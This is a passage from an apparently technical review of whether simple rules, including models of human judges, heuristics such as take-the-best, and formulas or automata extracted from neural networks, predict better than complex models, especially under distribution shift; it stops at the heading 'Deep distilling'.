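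A psychologist may depart from their own formula because they are tired or distracted, or because they have noticed something real that a weighted sum can't express. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels much of the inconsistency from tiredness and distraction and keeps whatever real observations they share. If modeling mainly removes inconsistency, it should do little for the averaged ratings. It made them slightly worse, since the averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis and their model 0.33. In the equation, averaging raised $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89, which halved the first term to 0.036, and raised $C$ from 0.08 to 0.13, which increased the second term to 0.052.

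The model of a typical judge predicts better than the judge as long as $C$ is below about 0.13, and $C$ was 0.08. For the average of the judges, the limit is about 0.09, and $C$ was 0.13, so the average predicted better than its model. Averaging had removed most of the noise, so what the formula left out was partly knowledge.

Results from the seven clinics fit the same explanation. The typical model beat the typical judge at five of them and lost at the two where $C$ was highest, 0.17 and 0.19. Its largest gain, 0.10, came at the one clinic where $C$ was negative, though that sample had only 42 patients.

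Averaging was also the better remedy, since the averaged ratings beat the typical model by 0.04. It takes more work, because every psychologist has to rate every patient. The equivalent of averaging for networks is an ensemble.

### Equal weights and random weights

Goldberg's account suggests that a model of a judge captures the judge's expertise without the noise. Dawes tested this and found that much of the expertise was unnecessary.

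In the best-known example, Dawes tried to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. A regression fitted on half of the students and tested on the rest made predictions that had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48, and the admissions committee's ratings gave 0.19.

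The committee's figure is weak evidence. It rests on only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year, and a correlation from a sample that small has a standard error of about 0.2. The committee had also admitted all of these students, so its ratings of them probably differed less than its ratings of all applicants, which tends to lower a correlation. The comparison between equal weights and regression doesn't have these problems.

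Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, then compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random. They fixed only the sign of each weight, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They drew the sizes by chance, made 10,000 such formulas for each task and averaged the correlations:

| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
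|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of colored ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

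The models beat the judges in every row. But random weights did about as well as the models in the first two rows and better in the next two, and equal weights beat the models everywhere. If the judges' weights had contained much special knowledge, they should have beaten weights drawn by chance. What the experts seem to have contributed was the choice of inputs and the direction of each one. Dawes gives a striking medical case of this. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were useless for predicting survival, while a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict it. (This resembles a concept bottleneck, with people supplying the concepts.)

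Exact weights matter little because formulas with the same signs tend to produce similar predictions. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated inputs on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation is higher if the inputs are positively related. Equal weights predict better than the average random formula because a random formula often puts nearly all its weight on a few inputs. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, their sum has a correlation of 0.57 with it.

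Weights fitted to outcomes should be better still, but an analyst has to estimate them from a sample. Dawes reports that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input before it beats equal weights on new cases. The results in the table fit this fairly well, since regression predicted much better than equal weights with 861 patients and 11 inputs, but worse with 90 students and 10 inputs. This is the trade-off between bias and variance from the previous section, and it concerns noise.

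Equal weights can also mislead after a distribution shift. Their sizes aren't tuned to the old data, but somebody has still chosen the inputs and the signs. If an analyst at the clinic gave equal weight to everything that predicts heart disease there, the formula would include the order for a second blood test, with a plus sign. In the nursing home, that formula would mislead in much the same way as the network.

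### How general the gain is

Colin Camerer reviewed the theory and evidence in 1981 and concluded that modeling a judge should help under "almost any realistic task conditions" (quoted in Armstrong, 2001, *Judgmental Bootstrapping*). Armstrong counted eleven direct comparisons of experts with their models. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and tied in two. In five of the eleven, however, the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to build them.

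*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers a much larger set, 259 tasks from 78 papers. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and the judges less consistent, and smaller when the judges had expertise or a chance to learn the task. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and experimenters had often built them so that nothing outside a linear formula could help, which favors the models. Karelaia and Hogarth also warn that only cases outside the original sample can really test such a model.

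Kaufmann and Wittmann kept closer to ordinary working conditions by excluding studies in which the judges received feedback. The remaining 35 studies covered 52 tasks. The gain averaged 0.07 across those tasks and was positive in 42 of them. It averaged 0.12 for novices, who were mostly students, and 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so it isn't clear that modeling helps them at all. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, showed that correcting for measurement error and similar flaws makes the gain look larger. On a subset of the 2016 studies, the corrected gain is 0.23. But the correction estimates what would happen with perfect measurements, so the uncorrected figure is the better guide to what a user would see.

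For a while, the main counterexample was a study by Robert Libby (1976), in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios per firm. On average the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Goldberg then noticed that several of the ratios were highly skewed by a few extreme firms, which distorts a linear regression. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. Both analyses used the same judges, firms and form of rule, so the reversal was due entirely to how the inputs were scaled. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, better than the average officer or model.

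The models did worse than the people they modeled in only one case on Armstrong's list, and the cause was different. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated the prospects of 26,197 conscripts, and researchers compared the ratings with later disciplinary offenses such as desertion. The models of the interviewers had a correlation of 0.216 with the outcome, compared with 0.230 for the interviewers themselves. The interviewers had favored recruits who seemed independent, a trait that Armstrong would not expect to prevent such offenses, and a model of their judgments would apply that preference to every recruit.

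Such a model at least makes the mistake visible. In another study that Armstrong describes, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 newly admitted patients would become violent. Their predictions relied heavily on how suspicious a patient seemed (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness had almost no relation to actual assaults (−0.03). The researchers could calculate the first correlation without knowing who had committed assaults, but they needed assault records to find out that relying on suspiciousness was a mistake.

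### What carries over to networks

Much of the gain from modeling people comes from removing their inconsistency, and a network with fixed weights has no inconsistency to remove. In Goldberg's data, the closest equivalent to a network is the average judgment of the 29 psychologists, and a model of that average was slightly less accurate than the average itself. Weather forecasters may be another fair comparison, because they get quick feedback on their accuracy, as a network does in training. For the one study of forecasters that tested four separate tasks, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from modeling them at 0.00 on each task.

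A distilled formula could still beat a perfectly consistent network. $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge, although psychologists often call it "consistency". A network that always gives the same answer but computes something nonlinear therefore also has an $R_s$ below 1. The formula beats this network if the network's nonlinear part is useless or harmful, meaning $C$ is low enough. This is the previous section's condition on the dropped part, restated in correlations. However, we can't use the equation to work out how a shift would affect an existing rule, because it holds exactly only when the analyst fits both regressions to the cases being scored.

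The methods also rank in opposite orders for human experts and for networks. In Goldberg's data the directly learned formula came first, the models of the judges second and the judges last. The order is the same in the other tasks for which Dawes reports a regression on new cases. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments the networks came first, the trees extracted from them second and the directly learned trees last. A likely reason is that the networks had learned well from the true labels, while the psychologists were poor predictors, and distilling a poor source can easily improve it. So the success of models of people doesn't show that a rule distilled from a network will beat a rule learned directly. Some of the rule-set experiments described later test this with a matching control.

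All of these regressions are output-based. Dawes recalls that Paul Hoffman, in an influential 1960 article, called such models "paramorphic" because they reproduce a judge's answers without describing how the judge reaches them. The results with random weights show that very different weights can give nearly the same answers, so a close match to the answers is poor evidence about the weights. Armstrong reports a case in which the source was a computer program, a highly complex model that a company used to forecast its market share and that nobody there understood. Armstrong and a colleague fitted a formula to its forecasts and found that 20.7 plus 0.6 times advertising reproduced 98% of their variation. This one-line rule was highly faithful to the program, but that doesn't establish that the program would have kept tracking advertising in a market unlike those it had been run on, or that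 either the rule or the program was accurate.

Goldberg's data would have allowed a test of distribution shift, because the seven clinics differed a good deal. The share of patients with psychosis ranged from 37% to 64%, and the typical judge's correlation with the diagnosis ranged from 0.15 to 0.43. But Goldberg split the profiles by taking every second one, every third one and so on, and never fitted a model of a judge at one clinic to test it at another. The closest substitute is the five-score formula, which was the same at every clinic. It beat the typical judge at six of the seven, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.56. This isn't a clean test on new clinics, because Goldberg had derived the formula in earlier work on the same collection of profiles. The formula was also learned directly rather than distilled.

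Correlation can also miss errors that appear after a shift to a new population. It measures whether sicker patients get higher scores, but it doesn't change if every score is too high or too low by the same amount. Dawes defends it for choosing the best applicants from a pool, where only the ranking matters. A monitor, however, usually raises an alarm when a score exceeds a fixed threshold. If every score rises equally in a new population, the monitor can produce many more false alarms even though its correlation with the truth stays the same.

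Meehl himself pointed out that a change that its inputs don't capture should hurt a formula most. A formula that predicts horse races from past form will still predict a win for a horse that has just broken its leg, because broken legs aren't among its inputs, though anyone at the track can see the problem. Armstrong says that no researcher has found this to be serious in practice. He advises using a model of a judge until something substantial changes, then overriding or rebuilding it, which assumes that a person is still watching for such changes.

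## Evidence from contests between simple heuristics and fuller models

Equal weights predicted well in Dawes's studies even though they ignore how much each input matters. Psychologists led by Gerd Gigerenzer later tested rules that also ignore most of the inputs. They fit these rules to true outcomes rather than to an expert's judgments or a network's outputs.

### How take-the-best works

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a family of "fast and frugal" heuristics, rules that need little information and little computation. The best known is take-the-best, which answers questions such as which of two cities has more homeless people per head. Its inputs are cues, coded 1 if they point to a higher value and 0 if they don't. If a cue by itself gives $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers on the pairs where it differs, its validity is

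$$v = \frac{R}{R + W}.$$

The user then follows three steps:

1. Look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Choose the object that has a 1 on that cue. (If no cue differs, guess.)

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, give real data for four American cities, with the most valid cue at the top:

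| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the user moves on to vacant homes, correctly picks Chicago and ignores the other four cues. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last cue, which correctly points to Los Angeles. Over all six pairs, take-the-best gives five right answers and needs an average of two cues per pair. Its one mistake is to pick New York over Chicago because New York has rent control. An equal-weights rule, which adds up the 1s, gives the same six answers.

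Rent control yields a prediction for four of these pairs, and three of those predictions are correct, so its validity here is 0.75. Its validity across all 50 cities is 0.90.

### The contest over 20 data sets

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with equal weights and multiple regression on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The data sets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers fitted each method to pairs of objects from a random half of each data set and tested it on pairs from the other half.

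Collins's review of *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, the book that contains the contest, reports that regression was right on 77% of the pairs it had been fitted to and take-the-best on 75%. On new pairs, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that equal weights finished between them on new pairs, although they had fitted the old pairs less well than regression. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues per decision on average, and the other two methods used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, they usually said take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

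Regression did badly partly because the researchers had split each numerical cue at its median, so that a city's unemployment rate became just "high" or "low". When regression could use the actual numbers, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. The samples were also very small. Collins notes that only two of the data sets had more than 100 objects and many had between 10 and 30. On the drop-out data that Collins describes in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, regression's accuracy fell from 72% on old pairs to 54% on new ones, barely better than guessing, while take-the-best's fell from 65% to 60%.

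Stronger methods had mixed results against take-the-best. A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, beat it by about three points on new pairs from the same 20 problems. Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) used the populations of German cities to compare take-the-best with a neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that predict from similar past cases. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and lost when they learned from more. But Chater and colleagues included the training cities in the test, which rewards overfitting. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on cities left out of training, take-the-best won at every sample size.

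### Why ignoring information helped

Sometimes the extra cues in a linear formula can't change its answer. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so the first cue on which two options differ always determines which one scores higher. Take-the-best, which decides on that cue alone, then gives the same answers as the formula. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in 4 of the 20 data sets.

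For the rest, Gigerenzer and Brighton offer the bias-variance argument, which they support with a comparison. Take-the-best ranks each cue on all the pairs where it differs. A "greedy" version ranks each cue after the first only on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The greedy version accounts for overlap between cues and fits old data better, but on new German cities it did worse than take-the-best and about as well as the more complex methods. Its later rankings are based on fewer pairs, so they depend more on accidents of the sample.

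Both versions produce an ordered list of the same cues, equally short and readable, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the analyst learned the list. The length of a distilled rule is therefore also a poor guide to how well it will generalize.

The advantage of the cruder ranking also depends on the data. The greedy version predicted better in one of the two artificial environments Gigerenzer and Brighton built, where the cues were unrelated to each other. In both environments, nearly all of the difference between the two versions came from variance.

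### Very small samples

Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, ran a larger contest on 63 data sets. When the methods learned from half of the objects, the average accuracy on the other half was:

| Method | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree (CART) | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Equal weights | 72.5% |

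The top three were nearly tied, and using a single cue scored only 1.3 points below the best. With only a few training pairs, the order changed, and equal weights generally did best.

Şimşek and Buckmann show why an analyst can learn a lot from a few pairs. Suppose a cue is right on 80% of pairs and the analyst has to learn which way it points. One informative pair gives the right direction with probability 0.8. The chance of a correct answer on the next pair is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 85% of the cue's maximum accuracy of 0.8. After three pairs it is about 0.74. An equal-weights rule learns only these directions, so it has an advantage when there are few pairs, but it improves little with more, which becomes a handicap.

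### Settings between the extremes

If simple rules predict better because they resist noise, a full model that also resists noise might predict better still. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) tested this with a continuous range of models from a heuristic to regression.

In their model for equal weights, the analyst knows the direction of each cue but not its weight. The prior distribution for each weight is half of a bell curve that starts at zero and has spread $\eta$, so its average is $\eta\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\eta$. If $\eta$ is tiny, the data can hardly move the weights, so they all stay near $0.8\eta$. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which object wins, so the model then acts as an equal-weights rule. If $\eta$ is huge, the prior has almost no influence and the model behaves like regression. A different prior,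 which limits how far the model corrects for overlap between cues, similarly links regression to take-the-best.

Parpart and colleagues ran both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, and an intermediate setting predicted best on every one. They conclude that heuristics succeed by acting as strong priors that roughly suit the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

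They also found that regression beat equal weights when both methods knew the direction of each cue. Much of regression's poor performance in the earlier contest therefore came from getting directions wrong in small samples. This agrees with Dawes's finding that most of what experts contribute is knowing the direction of each cue.

Two features of the simulations may have helped the intermediate models. Parpart and colleagues split pairs of objects, rather than the objects themselves, between training and test sets, so the same house could appear in both. They also plotted test accuracy for every setting, whereas in practice an analyst must choose a setting without seeing the test results. Even so, the intermediate models won on all 20 data sets, which is strong evidence that an analyst worried about noise doesn't need a short rule. A full model with a sensible penalty on its weights will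 usually do at least as well.

### What these contests leave untested

All of the contests so far test on held-out objects from the same source as the training data. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute take-the-best's robustness to the tendency of the best cues to stay valid across different subsets of the same class of objects. This explanation concerns sampling within one population, so it gives no assurance that the cues will stay valid in a new one. The Bayesian argument for using all the information has the same limit because it requires a correctly specified model. A model built on the assumption that the new population resembles the old one is misspecified if a spurious correlation in the old population does not hold in the new one.

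Take-the-best could be unusually fragile here. In the clinic, 80% of patients with an order for the second blood test are sick, compared with 20% of the others. If one patient has the order, another does not, and only one of them is sick, the patient with the order is the sick one with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), so the cue has a validity of 0.94. If no other cue has a higher validity, take-the-best checks the test order first and, whenever two patients differ on it, decides on that cue alone. At the hospital that orders the test only for unclear cases, the two percentages are reversed and the validity of the same cue is 0.06. In an equal-weights rule with five cues, this reversal would affect only one of the five votes.

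Hand quotes Hoadley, who warns that any variable's relationships may change and concludes, "don't make any variable dominant." Simple rules can let one variable dominate as easily as complex ones can, and take-the-best does so by design.

### Flu forecasts

Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of a complex model used under changing conditions. Google's engineers searched 50 million queries for those that tracked the share of American doctor visits due to flu, and combined 45 of them in a linear formula trained on data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. In 2009 it missed the swine flu, which arrived outside the usual winter season. Google then raised the number of queries to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *Google Flu Trends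 Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) cites a report from early 2013 that its estimates were more than double the official ones. Google closed the service in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has no adjustable parameters and predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends' was 0.38. The official figures are later revised, and with the first published versions, the only ones a forecaster would have had at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

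The rule was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, but it also had fresher information. Google Flu Trends inferred the level of flu from searches, which people also make out of curiosity when flu is in the news, while the rule started each week from a recent measurement. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried a rule that uses the figure from a year earlier. It is just as simple, but its average error was 0.73, nearly twice that of Google Flu Trends. A regression on last week's figure, refitted every week, did about as well as the winning rule on the final figures and slightly better on the first published ones, with an error of 0.24. The advantage came from the recent observation, which a complex model can also use. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou combined recent flu figures with search data. Their model outperformed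 every earlier model based on Google searches, including the last version of Google Flu Trends. Katsikopoulos and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

A summary that an analyst distills once and never updates gets no such weekly correction. Like Google Flu Trends, the clinic's three-line rule would still rely on relationships from the old data.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite other forecasting successes to support what they call the unstable-world principle, that simple rules do best where the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. One such rule predicts that customers will buy again if they bought something within a set number of months, and otherwise that they won't. With a nine-month cutoff, which managers chose from experience, it misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model. For a clothing firm the figures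 were 17% and 25%, and for an online music shop the two methods tied. In a later study of 60 data sets on repeat events such as purchases and hospital stays, this kind of rule also beat random forests, which average many decision trees. This is the best result for simple rules against a modern method, but these rules, too, rely on recent behavior. The comparisons also don't measure how much the customers had changed, so they can't show that the rule did better because of such changes.

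### Smaller losses or lower starting points

A method can lose little accuracy under a distribution shift because its accuracy was already low. Guessing by coin flip, for example, is right half the time before and after any shift. Comparisons therefore need to measure both how far a simple model's accuracy falls and whether it ends up above the complex model's.

In Hand's data on bank loans, a decision tree at first made better predictions than a linear classifier, but its lead later faded. The data cover 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997, with 17 facts about each. Hand fitted both models to every second customer among the first 5,000, then tracked both models' errors on other customers up to the 60,000th. The tree's lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer, about when the bank could have started to use either model, since it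 had to wait two years to learn who had repaid. Hand's explanation is that a linear classifier captures the broad differences between good and bad customers, which are likely to last, while the tree's additional gains come from finer details that are unlikely to last.

The linear classifier's performance fell less than the tree's, but this only brought it closer to the tree, and Hand doesn't claim that it moved clearly ahead. The example also involves only one bank and a single tree, which is itself a fairly readable model. In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed with a critic that classification methods had made substantial advances in recent years.

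Hand's claim that simple classifiers do almost as well as sophisticated ones rests partly on ten randomly chosen data sets. On these, a linear classifier achieved at least 85% of the improvement that the best published method made over always guessing the most common class. The remaining gap can still matter. On one of the data sets, the linear classifier misclassified 8.3% of cases, while the best method misclassified 1.4%.

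Other tests on tabular data give less support to simple models. In the smoking study by Dockès and colleagues, gradient boosting still outperformed a linear model despite the age gap. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built TableShift, a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks from areas such as health care and finance, each with a shift between training and test data. They found that models that were more accurate before the shift tended to be more accurate after it, in a roughly linear trend. Their models were mostly neural networks and ensembles of trees, so the trend may not hold for three-line rules.

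On this evidence, simple models usually perform slightly worse than complex ones before a distribution shift but sometimes decline less after it, which can bring them level. They clearly outperform complex models when the training sample is tiny or when they have more recent information, but neither advantage comes from robustness to shift.

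## Experiments that extract formulas, automata and programs from networks

The best results for distilled rules come from problems that follow exact rules, such as gravity, binary addition and simple formal languages. If an analyst recovers such a rule from a network, it stays correct however far new inputs are from the training data. House prices and drop-out rates probably follow no exact short rule, so the heuristics in the last section could only approximate them.

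### Formulas from a network that passes short messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks on simulated particles and then fitted formulas to the networks' internal parts. They used a graph network, which computes a "message", a list of numbers, for every pair of particles. One small network, $\phi^e$, computes the message from the properties $v$ of the two particles, such as mass, charge and position. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network, $\phi^v$, turns the sum into a prediction of that particle's acceleration:

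$$\bar{e}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j), \qquad \hat{a}_i = \phi^v(v_i, \bar{e}_i).$$

Newton's mechanics has the same structure. Each particle exerts a force on every other one, and dividing the sum of the forces on a particle by its mass gives its acceleration. But training doesn't require the messages to equal the forces, and with 100 numbers per message, it can spread the information across them in many ways.

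Cranmer and colleagues therefore made the messages compact. In some runs they allowed only as many numbers as the space has dimensions, two or three. In others they kept all 100 but penalized large values, which pushes the unneeded ones toward zero. They also sketched why this should work. If the predictions are right for any number of particles, $\phi^v$ has to give the same total whether it processes the messages together or one at a time:

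$$\phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_j e_j\Big) = \sum_j \phi^v(v_i, e_j).$$

So $\phi^v$ must be linear in the messages. If each message also has no more components than a force, the messages must be the forces, possibly rotated or stretched.

Across eight simulations, the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variation in the main message components of the unrestricted networks. When messages were limited to two or three numbers, the true forces explained at least 94.7%. The penalty worked about as well for gravity and springs, but for electric charges the forces explained less than 1% of the variation.

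The next step was symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division at random, keeps the formulas that fit best and recombines them. It returns several candidates of increasing complexity $c$, and Cranmer and colleagues picked the one with the largest value of $-\Delta \log(\text{error}) / \Delta c$, meaning the biggest proportional drop in error for each added bit of complexity. For particles joined by springs of length 1, at distance $r$ and with horizontal and vertical separations $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, this gave

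$$\phi^e_1 \approx 0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y - \frac{0.60\,\Delta x + 1.37\,\Delta y}{r} - 0.0025.$$

This is almost exactly $(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$, the spring law measured along one direction. The force is zero at $r = 1$ and grows in proportion to the stretch. The search sometimes failed, especially when the messages had not become compact.

The network also makes the search much easier. If a law has two parts with a billion candidate formulas each, a direct search has to consider $10^{18}$ combinations, while an analyst with a trained network can fit each part separately and consider only two billion formulas. Distillation can therefore be worthwhile even if a direct search would eventually find an equally good formula.

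### The dark-matter test

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known exact formula, and there they tested a distribution shift. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict each halo's overdensity (how much denser its surroundings are than the average, as a fraction of the average) from the properties of the halo and its neighbors. The messages in the trained network contained only one informative number, and symbolic regression produced

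$$\text{overdensity}_i \approx C_1 + \frac{S_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j} w(d_{ij})\,(M_j + C_4), \qquad w(d) = \frac{1}{C_5 + (C_6\,d)^{C_7}}.$$

Here $M$ is a halo's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between halos $i$ and $j$, and the $C$s are constants. The formula adds up the neighbors' masses, giving nearby ones more weight, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula that scientists might design by hand.

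For the shift, they removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before. The average errors were:

| | Training halos | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was worse than the network on the training halos but much better on the dense ones. The linear classifier in Hand's loan data, by contrast, only lost less accuracy. On the dense halos, the formula's predictions must have differed from the network's by at least 0.053 on average, so it can't have been faithful to the network there.

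This is probably the most striking result in favor of distilled rules, but it isn't pure distillation, because Cranmer and colleagues refitted the extracted formula's constants to the true overdensities of the training halos. Only the form of the formula came from the network. A useful control would be the hand-designed formula with its constants fitted to the same training halos. If that formula also held up on dense halos, less of the result would be due to the network. The network's error of 0.063 was also measured on the halos it was trained on, which makes a large network look better than it is, more so than a formula with seven constants. The result comes from one simulation, split in one way.

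The shift was also favorable, because gravity works the same way in dense and sparse regions. A clinical equivalent would be a nursing home where a given blood pressure means the same at age 80 as at age 50.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it moves between a fixed set of states. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged, and this works for strings of any length. To extract an automaton from a network, an analyst groups the network's hidden states into a few discrete states and records how each symbol changes the state.

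In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed a simple way to extract an automaton from a recurrent network. They divided the range of each hidden number into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals, or box, as one state. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in each possible symbol, recorded which box the network ended up in, and repeated this from every new box. With two intervals per number, a network with 8 hidden numbers has 256 boxes, but one with 50 has about $10^{15}$.

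*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tried this method on networks whose hidden state had at least 50 numbers. After 1,000 seconds, the method had often found more than 60,000 states and still had no complete automaton. An alternative, k-means clustering, groups the hidden states around a set of centers, but the analyst has to choose the number of centers in advance.

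The method that Weiss and colleagues developed starts with a single group and splits it only when necessary:

1. A standard learning algorithm called L\* has the network classify selected strings, then proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method builds a second automaton from the current grouping of hidden states and looks for a string on which the two automata disagree.
3. The network classifies that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* revises it. If the grouping was wrong, the method splits a group.
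4. This continues until the two automata agree or time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on networks that had learned seven simple benchmark languages, and it recovered all seven. They then tested it on networks trained on harder languages, defined by random ten-state automata. They had validated these networks on strings of up to 28 letters. On random strings of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 letters, the extracted automata agreed with the networks at least 99.8% of the time. In a larger set of 54 experiments, 36 of the extracted automata matched the true language exactly, so they are correct for strings of every length.

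These figures measure how faithfully the automata reproduce the networks' behavior, and with agreement this close, the automata can outperform the networks only slightly, if at all. The automata generalized to long strings because the networks already did.

Networks that had not generalized gave a different result. One network was trained to recognize simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found strings that the network wrongly accepted, such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found none. But the method never produced a usable automaton for this network. The last complete automaton it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.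 They call such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

Finite automata also can't express some simple rules. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognize balanced parentheses in strings nested up to 11 deep. A short program can do this at any depth by adding 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each closing one. A finite automaton can't count without limit, so each one the method produced worked only up to some depth, and each counterexample added one more level. The automata eventually reached a depth of 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings, but they would fail on more deeply nested strings.

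### Programs from hidden states

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks into Python programs. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then clusters the hidden states and checks whether the clusters can stand for bits or whole numbers. If so, it writes the network's updates as a table and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it.

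In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which represent the current digit of the answer and the carry, one bit each. The program extracted from the network adds digit by digit and carries, as children learn to do at school. Michaud and colleagues then used formal verification, a kind of computer-checked proof, to show that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof holds under every possible shift in the inputs, which no test set can guarantee, but it applies only to the program and not to the network.

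MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when the network's hidden states were too noisy to cluster cleanly, and when the network used continuous rather than discrete quantities, as it did to find the most frequent number in a list.

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, wrote programs from example inputs and outputs alone. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Many of these tasks therefore did not require extracting a program from a network. This comparison is roughly the directly learned control proposed in the first section, although GPT-4 Turbo had also learned from a great deal of human code.

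MIPS depends on the single hidden state that a recurrent network carries from step to step. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't work this way. A later section covers attempts to simplify them by clustering their representations.

### Deep distilling

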